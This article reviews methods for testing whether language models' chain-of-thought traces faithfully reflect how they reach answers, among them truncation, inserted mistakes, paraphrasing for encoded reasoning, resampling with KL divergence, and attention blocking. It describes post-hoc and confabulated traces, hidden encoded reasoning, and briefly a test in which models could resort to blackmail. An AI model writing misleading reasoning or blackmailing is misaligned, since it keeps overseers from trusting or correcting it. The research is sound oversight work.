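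AI agents build each tree, check it and repair the parts that fail. One check looks for steps that do more than the option shown to the user implies, which would commit the user to something they had not agreed to. Another looks for missing reasonable options. After Ye and colleagues adjusted the system with one expert in each of three fields, the checks matched the experts' judgments on 91% of held-out written test cases.

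In the philosophy study, five participants wrote a short essay after talking to ChatGPT, then explored a tree and revised the essay. One changed their mind about whether being identical differs from being indistinguishable. Another, who wrote about whether we should fear death, still thought we should, but now separated several readings of the question before answering. Everyone used ChatGPT before the tree, so extra thinking time may explain some of the revisions. Five other people used trees to judge how an AI assistant should respond to sensitive requests. One traced a whole group of poor responses to a single questionable assumption near the top of the tree.

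That is a form of diagnosis, but it applies only to answers in the tree. The agents write the decisions themselves instead of extracting them from the trace of a model that has already answered the question. Ye and colleagues chose this approach partly because traces often misrepresent the computation behind an answer. A tree can therefore show what an answer could depend on, but not what ChatGPT's answer did depend on. However, it can include premises that a trace leaves out. For the car question, a tree might include a decision about whether to count resale value, and the household could then add that premise to the original trace to see whether the advice changes.

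### Using a steering tool for diagnosis

The features that make a tool good at steering can make its results harder to interpret. Suppose the household uses Deep Interaction to change the mileage to 10,000, and the advice flips. The new mileage may be the reason, but the software also put the edit in bold, masked other numbers and perhaps had another model rewrite the trace, any of which could have affected the advice. The household could check by putting the original 15,000 through the same process. If the advice were still to buy the electric car, the new figure would be the more likely explanation for the flip.

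People who are steering also tend to change several things at once. One Hippo user deleted several nodes that seemed generic and was pleased with the shorter, more relevant answer, but there was no way to tell which deletion had made the difference.

Zhou and colleagues warn that if a user's correction is wrong, the model may follow it and justify the result. If the household typed 1,000 km by mistake, it might get a well-argued case for the petrol car. The user could take the fluent argument as confirmation that the correction was right, when it only shows that the model used the new figure.

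For diagnosis, the user also needs to keep the original answer and a record of what changed. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) presents a prototype that keeps both. In its example, a user asks for the "brother animal of a fox", and the trace includes the possibility that the phrase comes from a children's book. The user attaches a note to that passage, and the workspace creates a new continuation on a separate branch, leaving the original conversation intact. It records the edit, who made it, the passage it applied to and the text sent to the model. The user can then compare the two branches, but with only one continuation on each, a difference could still be due to chance.

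## Kinds of edit and what each one tests

Someone using these tools edits one trace at a time. To find out whether a model generally uses its traces, researchers make the same kind of edit to many traces and count how often the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues established this approach in 2023 with four tests for different ways a trace could misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

| Test | What the researchers change | What the model then writes | Possible failure under test |
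|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting short | They delete everything after a chosen sentence | Only the answer | Post-hoc reasoning |
| Inserting a mistake | They replace one sentence with a false version and delete what follows | The rest of the trace, then the answer | Post-hoc reasoning |
| Paraphrasing | They reword the opening sentences and delete what follows | The rest of the trace, then the answer | Encoded reasoning, in which the wording carries information that people can't read |
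| Filler | They replace the whole trace with dots | Only the answer | Unstated computation, in which the model benefits from the extra tokens whatever they say |

The model was a chat assistant with 175 billion parameters. It answered multiple-choice questions from eight standard sets, and the researchers sampled 100 traces per question. The traces averaged only four sentences, so the results may not apply to today's reasoning models, which write far more.

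### Cutting the trace short

Lanham and colleagues cut each trace after every sentence and asked the model for an answer each time. If the model gives the same answer as it did with the full trace, it did not need the text after the cut, which is evidence that the later text is post-hoc. The sentences before the cut may still have mattered. If the answer differs, the missing text probably contributed to the original answer by supplying either a premise or room to finish a calculation.

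The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

Reasoning models also write a lot after reaching their answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that, in five such models, 41–52% of the reasoning tokens came after the earliest step at which the model would have given its final answer. This may overstate how early the models settled, because a model can reach an answer, drop it and come back to it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that cutting a trace at a step classed as confabulated preserved or improved accuracy more often than cutting at a matched step elsewhere in the same trace. This suggests that the model had often settled on its answer before it wrote the confabulated step.

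### Inserting a mistake

In one of the algebra questions, 30% of an invented people, the Huhulians, own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model has to find what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four. In its original trace, it multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and correctly chose 7.2%.

Lanham and colleagues had a second model rewrite the sentence containing the 24%, replacing that figure with 20%. The first model continued from there, calculated 20% of 30% and got 6%. That was not one of the answer options, which were 0.084%, 24%, 4.67%, 7.2% and 15.6%, and the model chose 4.67%.

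The 6% is good evidence that the model used the altered sentence, because the figure in the question was still 24%. The final choice is harder to interpret. Lanham and colleagues present it as an example of the model picking the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% is. If the model had picked the closest option, its answer would have stayed the same, and the mistake would have had no measured effect.

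If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the false figure, corrected it, or used it and still reached the same answer. A changed answer suggests that the model used the text, although some answers would change by chance.

### Scoring the edits

To compare the eight question sets, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the original trace came before the cut or the mistake. Their score is the area over this curve, meaning the area between the curve and the 100% line:

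AOC = average, over all positions in the trace, of (1 − share of answers unchanged)

A score of 0 means the edits never changed the answer, and 0.5 means they changed it half the time, averaged over early and late positions. Each trace length has its own curve, and the final score gives more weight to the more common lengths.

| Question set | AOC, cutting short | AOC, inserted mistake | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
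|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| MMLU (exam questions, 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
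| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The edits affected answers most on the two question sets where the model did worst without a trace, and least where it could already answer nearly every question. But a trace can influence answers without improving them. On the logic questions, the trace raised accuracy by only one point, yet editing it had the second-largest effect of any set.

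Some of the 0.52 for algebra is probably due to chance. The model got only 43% of these problems right even with a trace, so continuing from an unedited sentence would often have produced a different answer too, and the score does not subtract these cases. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between algebra and easy science, because the algebra score is nearly as high when the trace is cut short, which involves no new reasoning.

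### Rewording the trace and replacing it with filler

The other two tests measure accuracy, not whether individual answers change. In the paraphrasing test, a model that had not seen the question reworded the opening of the trace. In the car example, it might turn step 3 into "Suppose they cover 15,000 km annually over a five-year period." A drop in accuracy could mean that the original wording carried hidden information or that the rewording lost some of the content. Accuracy stayed almost the same on nearly every set, so the exact phrasing probably wasn't what made the traces useful. The test would miss information hidden in the choice or order of the trace's points, because rewording keeps both.

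Filler, here a string of dots, gives the model extra tokens to process but no reasoning to read. If accuracy had risen above the level without a trace, the model could have been using those tokens for computation it did not write down. Accuracy did not rise, and on some sets it fell slightly when the string was long. This is evidence that extra computation alone does not explain why traces help, at least for this 2023 model. A model could still do unstated work while writing ordinary sentences.

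### Whether larger models rely less on their traces

Lanham and colleagues then compared models from one family, ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. Running every test on every model would have taken too much computation, so they measured how often each model gave the same answer with and without a trace. Answering without a trace is equivalent to cutting the trace before its first sentence. The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model did on seven of the eight sets, and more often than any other model on six.

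Lanham and colleagues also tested addition problems, varying the difficulty by asking for the sum of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. Larger models relied less on the trace at every difficulty, and models of the same size relied on it less for easier sums. The researchers suggest that the smallest models can't use a trace and that the largest often don't need one.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of open models. They found a similar trend under some conditions, but also a flaw in the measure. A weak model that habitually picks option A gives the same answer with and without a trace, so the measure counts its reasoning as post-hoc. To correct for this, they divided the same-answer rate by how often the model picked the same letter after they shuffled the options.

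With this correction, the small models no longer looked so unfaithful. The largest Llama 2 models still relied least on their traces, but the corrected score closely followed accuracy (R² = 0.74). The correction itself may create some of this link. A model that can find the right answer picks a different letter when the options are reordered, which makes the divisor small and the score high. The same-answer rate also largely reflects whether a model can solve the problem without the trace. A large model that can may still write an accurate trace, so the size result shows that larger models rely less on the text, but not necessarily that their reasoning is less faithful.

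### Replacing a step with its contradiction

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) uses a more recent version of the inserted mistake. A second model rewrites a step to contradict the original by flipping its logic, reversing a fact, negating a premise or swapping cause and effect. The tested model then regenerates everything after that step.

The notation comes from causal inference. For a question q, the original trace has steps s₁, …, sₙ and leads to the answer a. The expression do(s_k = s′_k) means that the experimenter forces step k to be the contradictory version s′_k, whatever the model would have written there. The new answer is a\*, and the score is

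φ = 1 − S(a, a\*)

where S rates from 0 to 1 how similar the two answers are in meaning. A score near 0 means that contradicting the step made almost no difference. Khanzadeh counts a violation when the similarity exceeds a threshold even though the edit was a strong one, and writes ρ for the share of cases with a violation. In the experiments, the tested model was an agent built on GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the similarity.

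| Type of question | Average φ | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

In one case, the edit put a denial that humans cause global warming at the start of the trace, but the final answer barely changed (S = 0.97). Khanzadeh concludes that such traces are "reasoning theater" and that the model's prior knowledge determines the answer.

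The evidence for this is weak. The setup describes 500 questions, but the discussion of results refers to 30 traces. The three violation rates cannot all come from 30 traces, because a rate of 96% needs at least 23 and a rate of 92% needs at least 12. The paper also doesn't give values for the thresholds that define a violation. All the edits were logic flips at the first step, so the model had the rest of the trace to recover.

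Khanzadeh also reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in later steps and returned to its original view. Such an agent has read the edited step and rejected it, so its unchanged answer doesn't show that the text had no role. The contrast with mathematics is more believable because it matches the pattern in Lanham and colleagues' scores. A model can recall what causes global warming but usually has to work out a sum.

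### Edits that imply a particular answer

A stricter test is whether the answer changes to the one the edited text implies. Tan (2023), in *Causal Abstraction for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Arithmetic Word Problems*, gives an example about a raspberry bush with 6 clusters of 20 fruit and 67 more berries elsewhere. The trace correctly puts 120 berries in the clusters. Tan changed this to 206, and Google's PaLM Bison continued with 206 + 67 = 273, the total the edit implies. Across 27 problems, edits to intermediate figures produced the implied answer about 80% of the time for PaLM Bison, 66% for Cohere's Command and 60% for GPT-3.5. A random change would rarely produce the implied number, so a match is much stronger evidence that the answer depends on the trace than a different answer alone.

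*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to 12 models on four kinds of task. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by filling in a checklist and adding up the points. If someone flips an item from true to false, the grade should change by a known amount. Many models gave grades that matched their own checklists but did not update the grades properly after an edit. On three of the four tasks, the share of cases that passed was 18 to 23 percentage points lower when the model had to follow the edit as well as match its own checklist.

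The largest drop came in a task where models trace how a short computer program runs. The biggest model, Qwen3-235B, gave a result consistent with its own trace 74% of the time, but it also gave the result implied by the edited trace only 16% of the time. It could still work out the true output from the program, so not following a false trace may be reasonable. These figures measure how well edits to a checklist or trace steer the models, not whether the original was accurate. The gap largely disappeared when an external tool did the final calculation, because the model then only had to pass on the edited content. Models with built-in reasoning ran with it switched off, so the results may not apply to long reasoning traces.

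*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), the broader of these two benchmarks, tests reasoning models on 7,186 problems in seven areas, including code, mathematics and legal decisions. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers put this argument at the start of a model's reasoning, let the model continue, and compared the result with what the model wrote without the argument. They used only cases where the argument opposed the model's original reasoning.

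A model's output passes if it meets three conditions:

- Its original reasoning and answer agree.
- After the edit, the planted argument, the new reasoning and the answer agree, or the model explains why it departs from what came before.
- The edit changes the position taken in either the reasoning or the answer.

Suppose someone plants a flawed argument for the petrol car in our example. If the model goes on to argue for the petrol car and recommends it, it passes. If it argues for the petrol car but then recommends the electric one without explanation, it fails.

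Across 12 open models, 49.7% of outputs failed. Qwen3-32B passed 73% of the time and gpt-oss-120b only 28%. Pass rates were lowest for code (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest for legal decisions (70%). Most failures came from the second condition, often because a model silently switched back to its original view. Accuracy was almost unrelated to the pass rate after Han and colleagues accounted for differences between models and tasks. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers lowered the pass rate from 60% to 46% in one model family and from 61% to 51% in another.

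The third condition labels some traces "unfaithful" that few people would call dishonest. If the model openly points out the flaw in the argument for the petrol car and returns to the electric one, it fails under the formula because neither its position nor its answer has changed. This condition caused fewer failures than the second, so the main finding probably still holds, but a low score can partly mean that a model is hard to mislead.

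### Why dependence on the text is not faithfulness

These tests all measure whether a model responds to altered text, not whether the original trace was faithful. Lanham and colleagues say that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that reasoning which affects the answer can be unfaithful.

In the car example, someone could delete the calculation in step 4. A model that can multiply 15,000 × 5 × 0.06 without writing it out would still recommend the electric car. Step 4 would look unnecessary, even though it may accurately show how the model did the calculation the first time. Nikankin and colleagues found that changing or removing a single step rarely mattered in the traces they studied.

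Deletion tests can also overstate how much a model depends on its reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 recent models. OpenAI's o4-mini seemed to depend on its reasoning the most. When it classified film reviews as positive or negative, deleting a sentence changed its answer 88% of the time, and keeping only one sentence reproduced the original answer just 1.6% of the time. Random guessing between the two options would match the original answer about half the time, so the 1.6% suggests that many of the outputs contained no usable answer. In that case, the 88% would not measure dependence on the reasoning.

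Even when a text edit changes the answer as predicted, the result may overstate how much the original computation used that step. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) tested this with chains of made-up facts that a small model, Qwen3-4B, had to look up one after another. Editing a step's text produced the predicted answer 88% of the time. When they instead kept the text and replaced only the model's internal activity at that step with activity from a run in which the step was different, the model gave the predicted answer 77% of the time. They recommend treating scores from text edits as upper bounds. Some of the gap may come from the replacement method, since replacing the activity for the underlying fact in the question worked only 83% of the time.

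One way to evaluate a measure of faithfulness is to check how often it rates a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one, as *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) proposes. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, made a comparison of this kind with 633 traces from two small open models that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The measure was the average change in the probability of the answer when software removed one step at a time:

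score = (1/T) × Σᵢ |P(answer | full trace) − P(answer | trace without step i)|

Here T is the number of steps. A higher score means the answer depends more on the text, which researchers have usually taken as a sign of faithfulness. But a randomly chosen faithful trace outscored a randomly chosen unfaithful one only 35% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Among traces with correct answers, those labelled faithful averaged 0.23 and those labelled post-hoc averaged 0.41.

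Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, while one that has built an argument towards an answer it couldn't otherwise reach may need every line. The labels may be wrong, because the people who labelled the traces could not see inside the models. They may also have judged traces with wrong answers more harshly, but that can't explain why the measure ranked traces backwards even when all the answers were correct.

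A second experiment avoided human labels. It used traces from problems that the models first got wrong, then got right after a user suggested the answer, without mentioning the suggestion in their reasoning. The measure generally scored these traces higher than traces from problems the models had solved unaided. That fits the explanation but is not fully independent support, because the models would find problems they could already solve easier to solve again with a step missing.

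## Measuring a step's influence by repeated sampling

A model continues an edited trace by random sampling, so a single re-run gives little information about the edit's effect. Suppose a model recommends the electric car half the time, whatever mileage its trace assumes. One run with 15,000 km and one with 10,000 km would give different advice half the time, even though the mileage had no effect. If the model recommended the electric car 90% of the time, the two runs would still disagree 18% of the time.

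Drawing more rollouts helps, but slowly. If the true share of "electric" answers is p, the share among n rollouts has a standard error (roughly, a typical error) of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With an even split and 100 rollouts, the standard error is √(0.25 / 100) = 0.05, or five percentage points, so an observed 50% is compatible with a true share of about 40% to 60%. The difference between two sets of 100 rollouts has a standard error of about seven points, so a ten-point shift in the advice caused by an edit could easily go unnoticed. Halving these errors takes four times as many rollouts.

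### Comparing two distributions of answers

When there are only two possible answers, a researcher can subtract one percentage from the other. A mathematics problem may draw a dozen different answers, and one step can shift several of them at once. Bogdan and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It gives a single number for how much one distribution, P, differs from another, Q:

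D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a))

For each answer a, the formula divides the probability of a under P by its probability under Q and takes the natural logarithm. It then averages these logarithms, weighting each answer by its probability under P. The result, measured in nats, is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

### Counterfactual importance

Counterfactual importance measures how far the distribution of answers shifts when a step with a different meaning takes the place of the original. Bogdan and colleagues calculate it for a sentence Sᵢ in four stages:

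1. They keep the trace up to and including Sᵢ and draw 100 rollouts, whose answers give the distribution p(A).
2. They cut the trace just before Sᵢ and draw 100 more. Each of these starts with a new sentence, Tᵢ, that the model writes in place of Sᵢ, and ends in an answer A′.
3. They discard the rollouts from the second set in which Tᵢ means nearly the same as Sᵢ.
4. They calculate the divergence between the two sets of answers.

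importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL(p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A))

The symbol ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The replacements are sampled from the model rather than written by hand, so each one is text the model could plausibly have produced at that point.

Suppose that 90% of rollouts recommend the electric car when they keep the mileage step, and 40% do so when a different step replaces it. These rates are invented. The replacement distribution comes first in the formula, so the importance of the mileage step is

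0.40 × ln(0.40 / 0.90) + 0.60 × ln(0.60 / 0.10) ≈ −0.324 + 1.075 ≈ 0.75 nats

The order of the two distributions matters, because putting the original first would give 0.55. The score also doesn't show the direction of the change. A step that lowered the share of "electric" from 60% to 10% would score 0.75 too, so a reader needs the percentages as well. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) makes this point about KL-based measures in general and contrasts them with a measure of advantage, which shows whether a step moves the model towards the target answer or away from it.

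The third stage can change the result considerably. Suppose that 60 of the 100 replacement steps assume 15,000 km again in slightly different words, and that 90% of the rollouts from these steps recommend the electric car. The other 40 replacements differ, and 40% of their rollouts recommend it. Without the filter, the overall share would be 70% and the divergence only 0.15 nats. The mileage would appear to matter much less because the model often chose the same figure again.

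To compare meanings, the software converts both sentences into embeddings and calculates their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. Bogdan and colleagues count two sentences as different if their similarity is below 0.8. They chose 0.8 because it was the median for their data, so about half of all replacements count as different. As with grouping by embeddings, the filter may treat 15,000 km and 10,000 km as the same assumption, and it would then discard the rollouts that reverse the advice.

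At some positions the model nearly always writes the same thing, so few rollouts survive the filter. Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores become unreliable with fewer than about ten surviving rollouts. Because the divergence can't be negative, random error also tends to push it upwards. For a step with no effect on a two-way choice, comparing two sets of 100 answers would still give about 0.01 nats on average, and comparing a set of 100 with a set of ten would give roughly 0.06. The formula also divides by zero if an answer appears among the replacement rollouts but never among the originals. A common remedy is to add a small number to every count.

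### How many bits does 66666 have in base 16?

Bogdan and colleagues applied the measure to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, because no sentence can change the answer to a problem that the model always gets right. For each problem they took one trace that ended in a correct answer and one that ended in a wrong one.

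One problem is to find how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four bits, which makes 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count.

By sentence 8, the model has multiplied five by four to get 20, which is the wrong answer. It checks whether the rule always holds and concludes that it does. It expresses doubt in sentence 12, and in sentence 13 it proposes computing the number's decimal value first. That value is 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288), so the number has 19 bits. The model then points out that this conflicts with its earlier answer and rechecks its arithmetic. In sentence 66, it gives leading zeros as a possible explanation for the difference.

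The share of rollouts that ended in the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumped at sentence 13. No other sentence in the trace had a higher counterfactual importance. Some of the model's alternatives to sentence 13 looked promising. One began with the first digit and correctly gave it as 0110, the fact that solves the problem, but its rollout still ended in a wrong answer. Another led to the right answer, but it only reworded sentence 13's proposal to convert to decimal, and the filter is meant to remove such replacements.

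Making the model answer immediately after sentence 13 doesn't reveal that sentence's importance, because the model has decided to do the conversion but hasn't done it yet, and the only result in the text is still 20.

The mistaken assumption in this trace is that every digit adds four bits. It appears in sentence 2, and sentence 8 depends on it. The most important sentence, sentence 13, doesn't mention the assumption and matters because it starts a different method that doesn't need it. A high score therefore shows where the reasoning could have gone another way, which may not be where the questionable premise appears. In a summary of the study on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Bogdan and Macar warn that readers will often overlook sentences like sentence 13.

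Bogdan and colleagues' public online viewer lists this trace as "Hex to Binary". It draws each trace as a graph, with larger nodes for more important sentences and dashed lines between sentences that affect each other. Hovering over a node shows what else the model wrote at that point, so readers don't have to run any samples themselves. The code and the rollouts for the mathematics problems are also public.

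### Which kinds of sentence mattered most

Among the common kinds of sentence in the 20 traces, plans and expressions of uncertainty, including changes of course such as sentence 12, scored highest for importance. Calculations and recalled facts scored lower, and statements of the final answer scored lowest. A smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed a similar pattern on the same problems.

A calculation can be necessary and still have a low score. Once a model has decided to convert a number to decimal, almost every rollout will contain the same multiplications, so resampling one of them changes little. A sentence's position may also affect its score. Final answers come near the end, when little can still change. Restatements of the problem, which come at the start, had fairly high scores.

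The same rollouts can show how one sentence affects another. For a later sentence F, Bogdan and colleagues calculate

effect of Sᵢ on F = P(F appears | Sᵢ kept) − P(F appears | a different sentence replaces Sᵢ)

where F "appears" if a rollout contains a sentence close to it in meaning.

In one example, the model was asked how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. It counted the 4s in the units place as 48 instead of 49, and so got a difference of 89 instead of 90. The sentence that added up the 4s, including this error, made the model 22 percentage points less likely to recheck the 4s in the hundreds place later. A later sentence, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference", made it 32 points more likely to go through each step again, but the trace still ended in a wrong answer.

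### Agreement with attention-based methods

Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with two methods that use attention, the internal mechanism through which a Transformer draws on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head assigns weights to the earlier tokens.

Some heads, which the study calls receiver heads, concentrate on a few sentences throughout the rest of the trace. Sentences that received more weight from these heads tended to have larger effects on later sentences in the resampling data, with an average rank correlation of 0.22. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both methods rank the sentences identically, and 0 would mean no relationship.) The correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 traces. Plans and expressions of uncertainty also received a lot of attention from receiver heads, but so did sentences that check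 earlier work, even though their counterfactual importance was low.

High attention to a sentence does not prove that it had an effect, so the other method is an intervention. The researchers blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed for each token in later sentences. These effects had an average correlation of 0.20 with the resampling results, and 0.34 for pairs of sentences fewer than five apart. The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces. In the base-16 trace, blocking sentence 12, where the model decides to check its answer, had a marked effect on sentence 43, which reports the conflicting 19 bits, and on sentence 66.

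Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial because the methods measure partly different things and the resampling data are noisy. Blocking attention mainly captures direct effects, while resampling also captures indirect ones. Still, the agreement is consistent but weak, and with correlations of about 0.2, the two methods could often pick different sentences in the same trace. Blocking attention also puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, which could distort the results.

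### When the model writes the step again

A step's content can reappear in the trace after the model replaces the step. The model may replace the mileage step with a remark about fuel prices, then write "Say they drive 15,000 km a year" two sentences later. The advice will then probably stay the same, and the mileage will seem unimportant.

Macar and colleagues measure this tendency as resilience, the number of times a step's content must be removed before the model stops writing it again. Their software cuts the trace at the step, generates a new continuation and finds the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If that sentence is similar enough, the software cuts the trace there and tries again. It stops when it finds no close match or reaches a set limit. If the 15,000 km figure came back twice and then did not reappear, the software would have removed it three times, but the published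 algorithm would give a score of 2 because it counts the returns.

The study also defines a stricter version of counterfactual importance, called counterfactual++ importance. It uses only rollouts in which the content never returns:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL(p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A))

The condition now covers every sentence from position i to the end, not only the immediate replacement. In the car example, if only 20% of the rollouts that never return to 15,000 km recommend the electric car, the score rises from 0.75 to 1.36 nats. In a test where models could resort to blackmail, Macar and colleagues found that the ordinary measure gave every kind of sentence a similar score, while the stricter one separated the kinds more clearly.

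The stricter measure is harder to interpret because the model's output determines which rollouts stay free of the content, and those rollouts may differ in other ways. For example, a rollout that never assumes a mileage may instead ask the household how far it drives, or compare the cars on comfort. The change in advice would then partly reflect that difference. If the content usually comes back, few rollouts will qualify, which makes the estimate noisier.

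### What resampling costs

The traces in Bogdan and colleagues' study averaged about 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. The 100 rollouts drawn after one sentence can also serve as the rollouts drawn before the next, so the method needs about 100 per sentence. Rollouts from early sentences have to generate almost the whole trace and those from late sentences only the end, which averages out at about half the trace. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, use this reasoning to estimate the cost of their own, similar method. Applied here, it gives

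144 × 100 × 4,208 / 2 ≈ 30 million tokens

This is about 7,200 times as many tokens as the original trace. The number of tokens needed to test every sentence also grows with the square of the trace's length, because a longer trace has more sentences to test and the rollouts are longer. Bachmann and colleagues say that models now regularly write 128,000 tokens on difficult mathematics questions. With sentences of the same average length, a full analysis of one such trace would take about 28 billion tokens.

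Rollouts from the same point can run in parallel and share the processing of the text before it, which saves time. A researcher can also test fewer points, but each result then applies to a block of text instead of a sentence. For their summary statistics, Bachmann and colleagues describe using 15 points per trace and 128 rollouts at each, which would take about 4 million tokens for a 4,208-token trace. Macar and colleagues call the computation required the main limitation of resampling and consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model while it runs.

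For a hiring task, Macar and colleagues instead spread the sampling over many traces. They generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé and drew only one rollout from each sentence. Because one rollout gives almost no information about a single sentence's effect, the software grouped sentences with similar meanings and averaged the change in the rate of "yes" decisions over each group. This estimates the typical effect of a kind of statement, such as "the candidate is too senior", but can't show whether that statement was decisive in a particular trace.

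### Measuring effects on text that already exists

Another approach takes less computation because it generates no new text. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, which measures how much each unit of a text, such as a sentence, contributed to the probability of the units after it. AttriCoT removes one unit, runs the remaining text through the model, and records the probability the model assigns to the original wording of each later unit.

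For a later unit yₜ, the method models the average log probability per token as a sum:

log probability of yₜ ≈ γₜ + Σ (αₛ,ₜ for each unit s of the question that is present) + Σ (β_τ,ₜ for each earlier unit τ of the output that is present)

Each α or β is the importance of one unit for yₜ, and γₜ is a constant. When the software removes one unit at a time, a unit's importance is essentially the drop in log probability that its removal causes. If the tokens of step 4 in the car trace had an average log probability of −0.2 with the mileage step and −1.5 without it, the mileage step's importance for step 4 would be 1.3.

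A trace of 144 sentences needs about 150 passes through the model, including a few for the sentences of the question. These passes process about 0.6 million tokens and generate none. The same passes give the effects on every later sentence, so the number of passes grows only in proportion to the number of sentences.

AttriCoT can also test the influence of sentences in the question. In the car example, someone could delete the household's remark about liking electric cars and see whether "Assume 15,000 km a year" becomes less probable. If it does, the remark may have influenced the assumption.

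Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT with four open reasoning models. They removed the units that each method ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the later text fell. On school mathematics problems, AttriCoT scored 3% to 19% higher than the stronger version of Bogdan and colleagues' attention-blocking method, depending on the model. It also nearly always came first on four harder sets. This test favours AttriCoT because it scores methods on almost the same quantity that AttriCoT estimates.

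Wei and colleagues also asked language models to read the traces and rank the earlier units by importance. On the school problems, AttriCoT scored 41% to 131% higher than the best of these rankings. Asking a model which steps matter is therefore a poor substitute for removing them and measuring the result, even when the model wrote the trace itself.

However, a fall in the probability of the existing text doesn't show what the model would have written instead. Without the mileage step, the exact wording of step 4 might become much less likely while the advice stayed the same. Removing one unit also misses cases where either of two sentences would have been enough. If the trace gives the mileage twice, deleting one mention may have little effect. A version that also removes pairs of units could help, but in the tests it improved the scores only slightly. The additive formula can't represent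 these either-or relationships.

### Necessity and the chance of success

Other measures are based on whether a step helps the model reach the right answer. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) adapts two ideas from the theory of causation. A chain of steps is sufficient if it produces the correct answer, and a step is necessary if the correct answer requires it. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) combines the two, so a step scores highly if the chain succeeds with it and fails when an alternative replaces it.

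Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, estimated PNS for the reasoning on ten questions. They replaced a step with an incompatible one, regenerated the rest of the trace and checked whether the answer was still correct. After they pruned the traces, the average score rose from 0.41 to 0.88 and the lowest from 0.21 to 0.67. They conclude that the original traces contained many unnecessary steps.

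Part of that rise is automatic, because removing low-scoring steps raises the average of those that remain. A step might also score highly even though the model doesn't need it, because the model could manage without the step but go wrong when a false, incompatible one replaces it.

Bachmann and colleagues measure the chance of success directly. The potential of a partial trace is the probability that the model will reach the correct answer if it continues from there:

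potential ≈ (correct rollouts from this point) / (all rollouts from this point)

They calculated the potential with 128 rollouts per point for six models on problems from a mathematics competition. A change in potential can be positive or negative, so unlike the KL divergence, it can distinguish a useful step from a harmful one. They prove that, averaged over traces that end correctly, the potential can't fall as the trace gets longer. But depending on the model, 55% to 85% of individual correct traces had at least one drop of more than ten percentage points between one of the 20 measured points and the next.

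Steps that look easy sometimes raised the potential more than steps that look hard. In one trace, a small model set up two equations and solved for the first unknown, which raised the potential only a little. Substituting that value to find the second unknown looks much easier but raised the potential more.

In other traces the potential stayed below 5% until almost the end, although the final answer was correct. Bachmann and colleagues attribute nearly all of these cases to guessing. This pattern appeared in 20% of the correct traces from the smallest Qwen2.5 model they tested and in none from Qwen3-32B. In one example from another small model, the trace included a statement that the reasoning didn't support the answer. The steps before such an answer would reveal little about the assumptions behind it, however relevant they seemed.

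Potential requires a known correct answer, which the household's question doesn't have. Bachmann and colleagues also define stability, which measures how often the rollouts reach the original trace's answer. If the share of rollouts recommending the electric car rose from 50% after step 2 to 90% after step 3, the model would have largely settled its advice when it chose the mileage.

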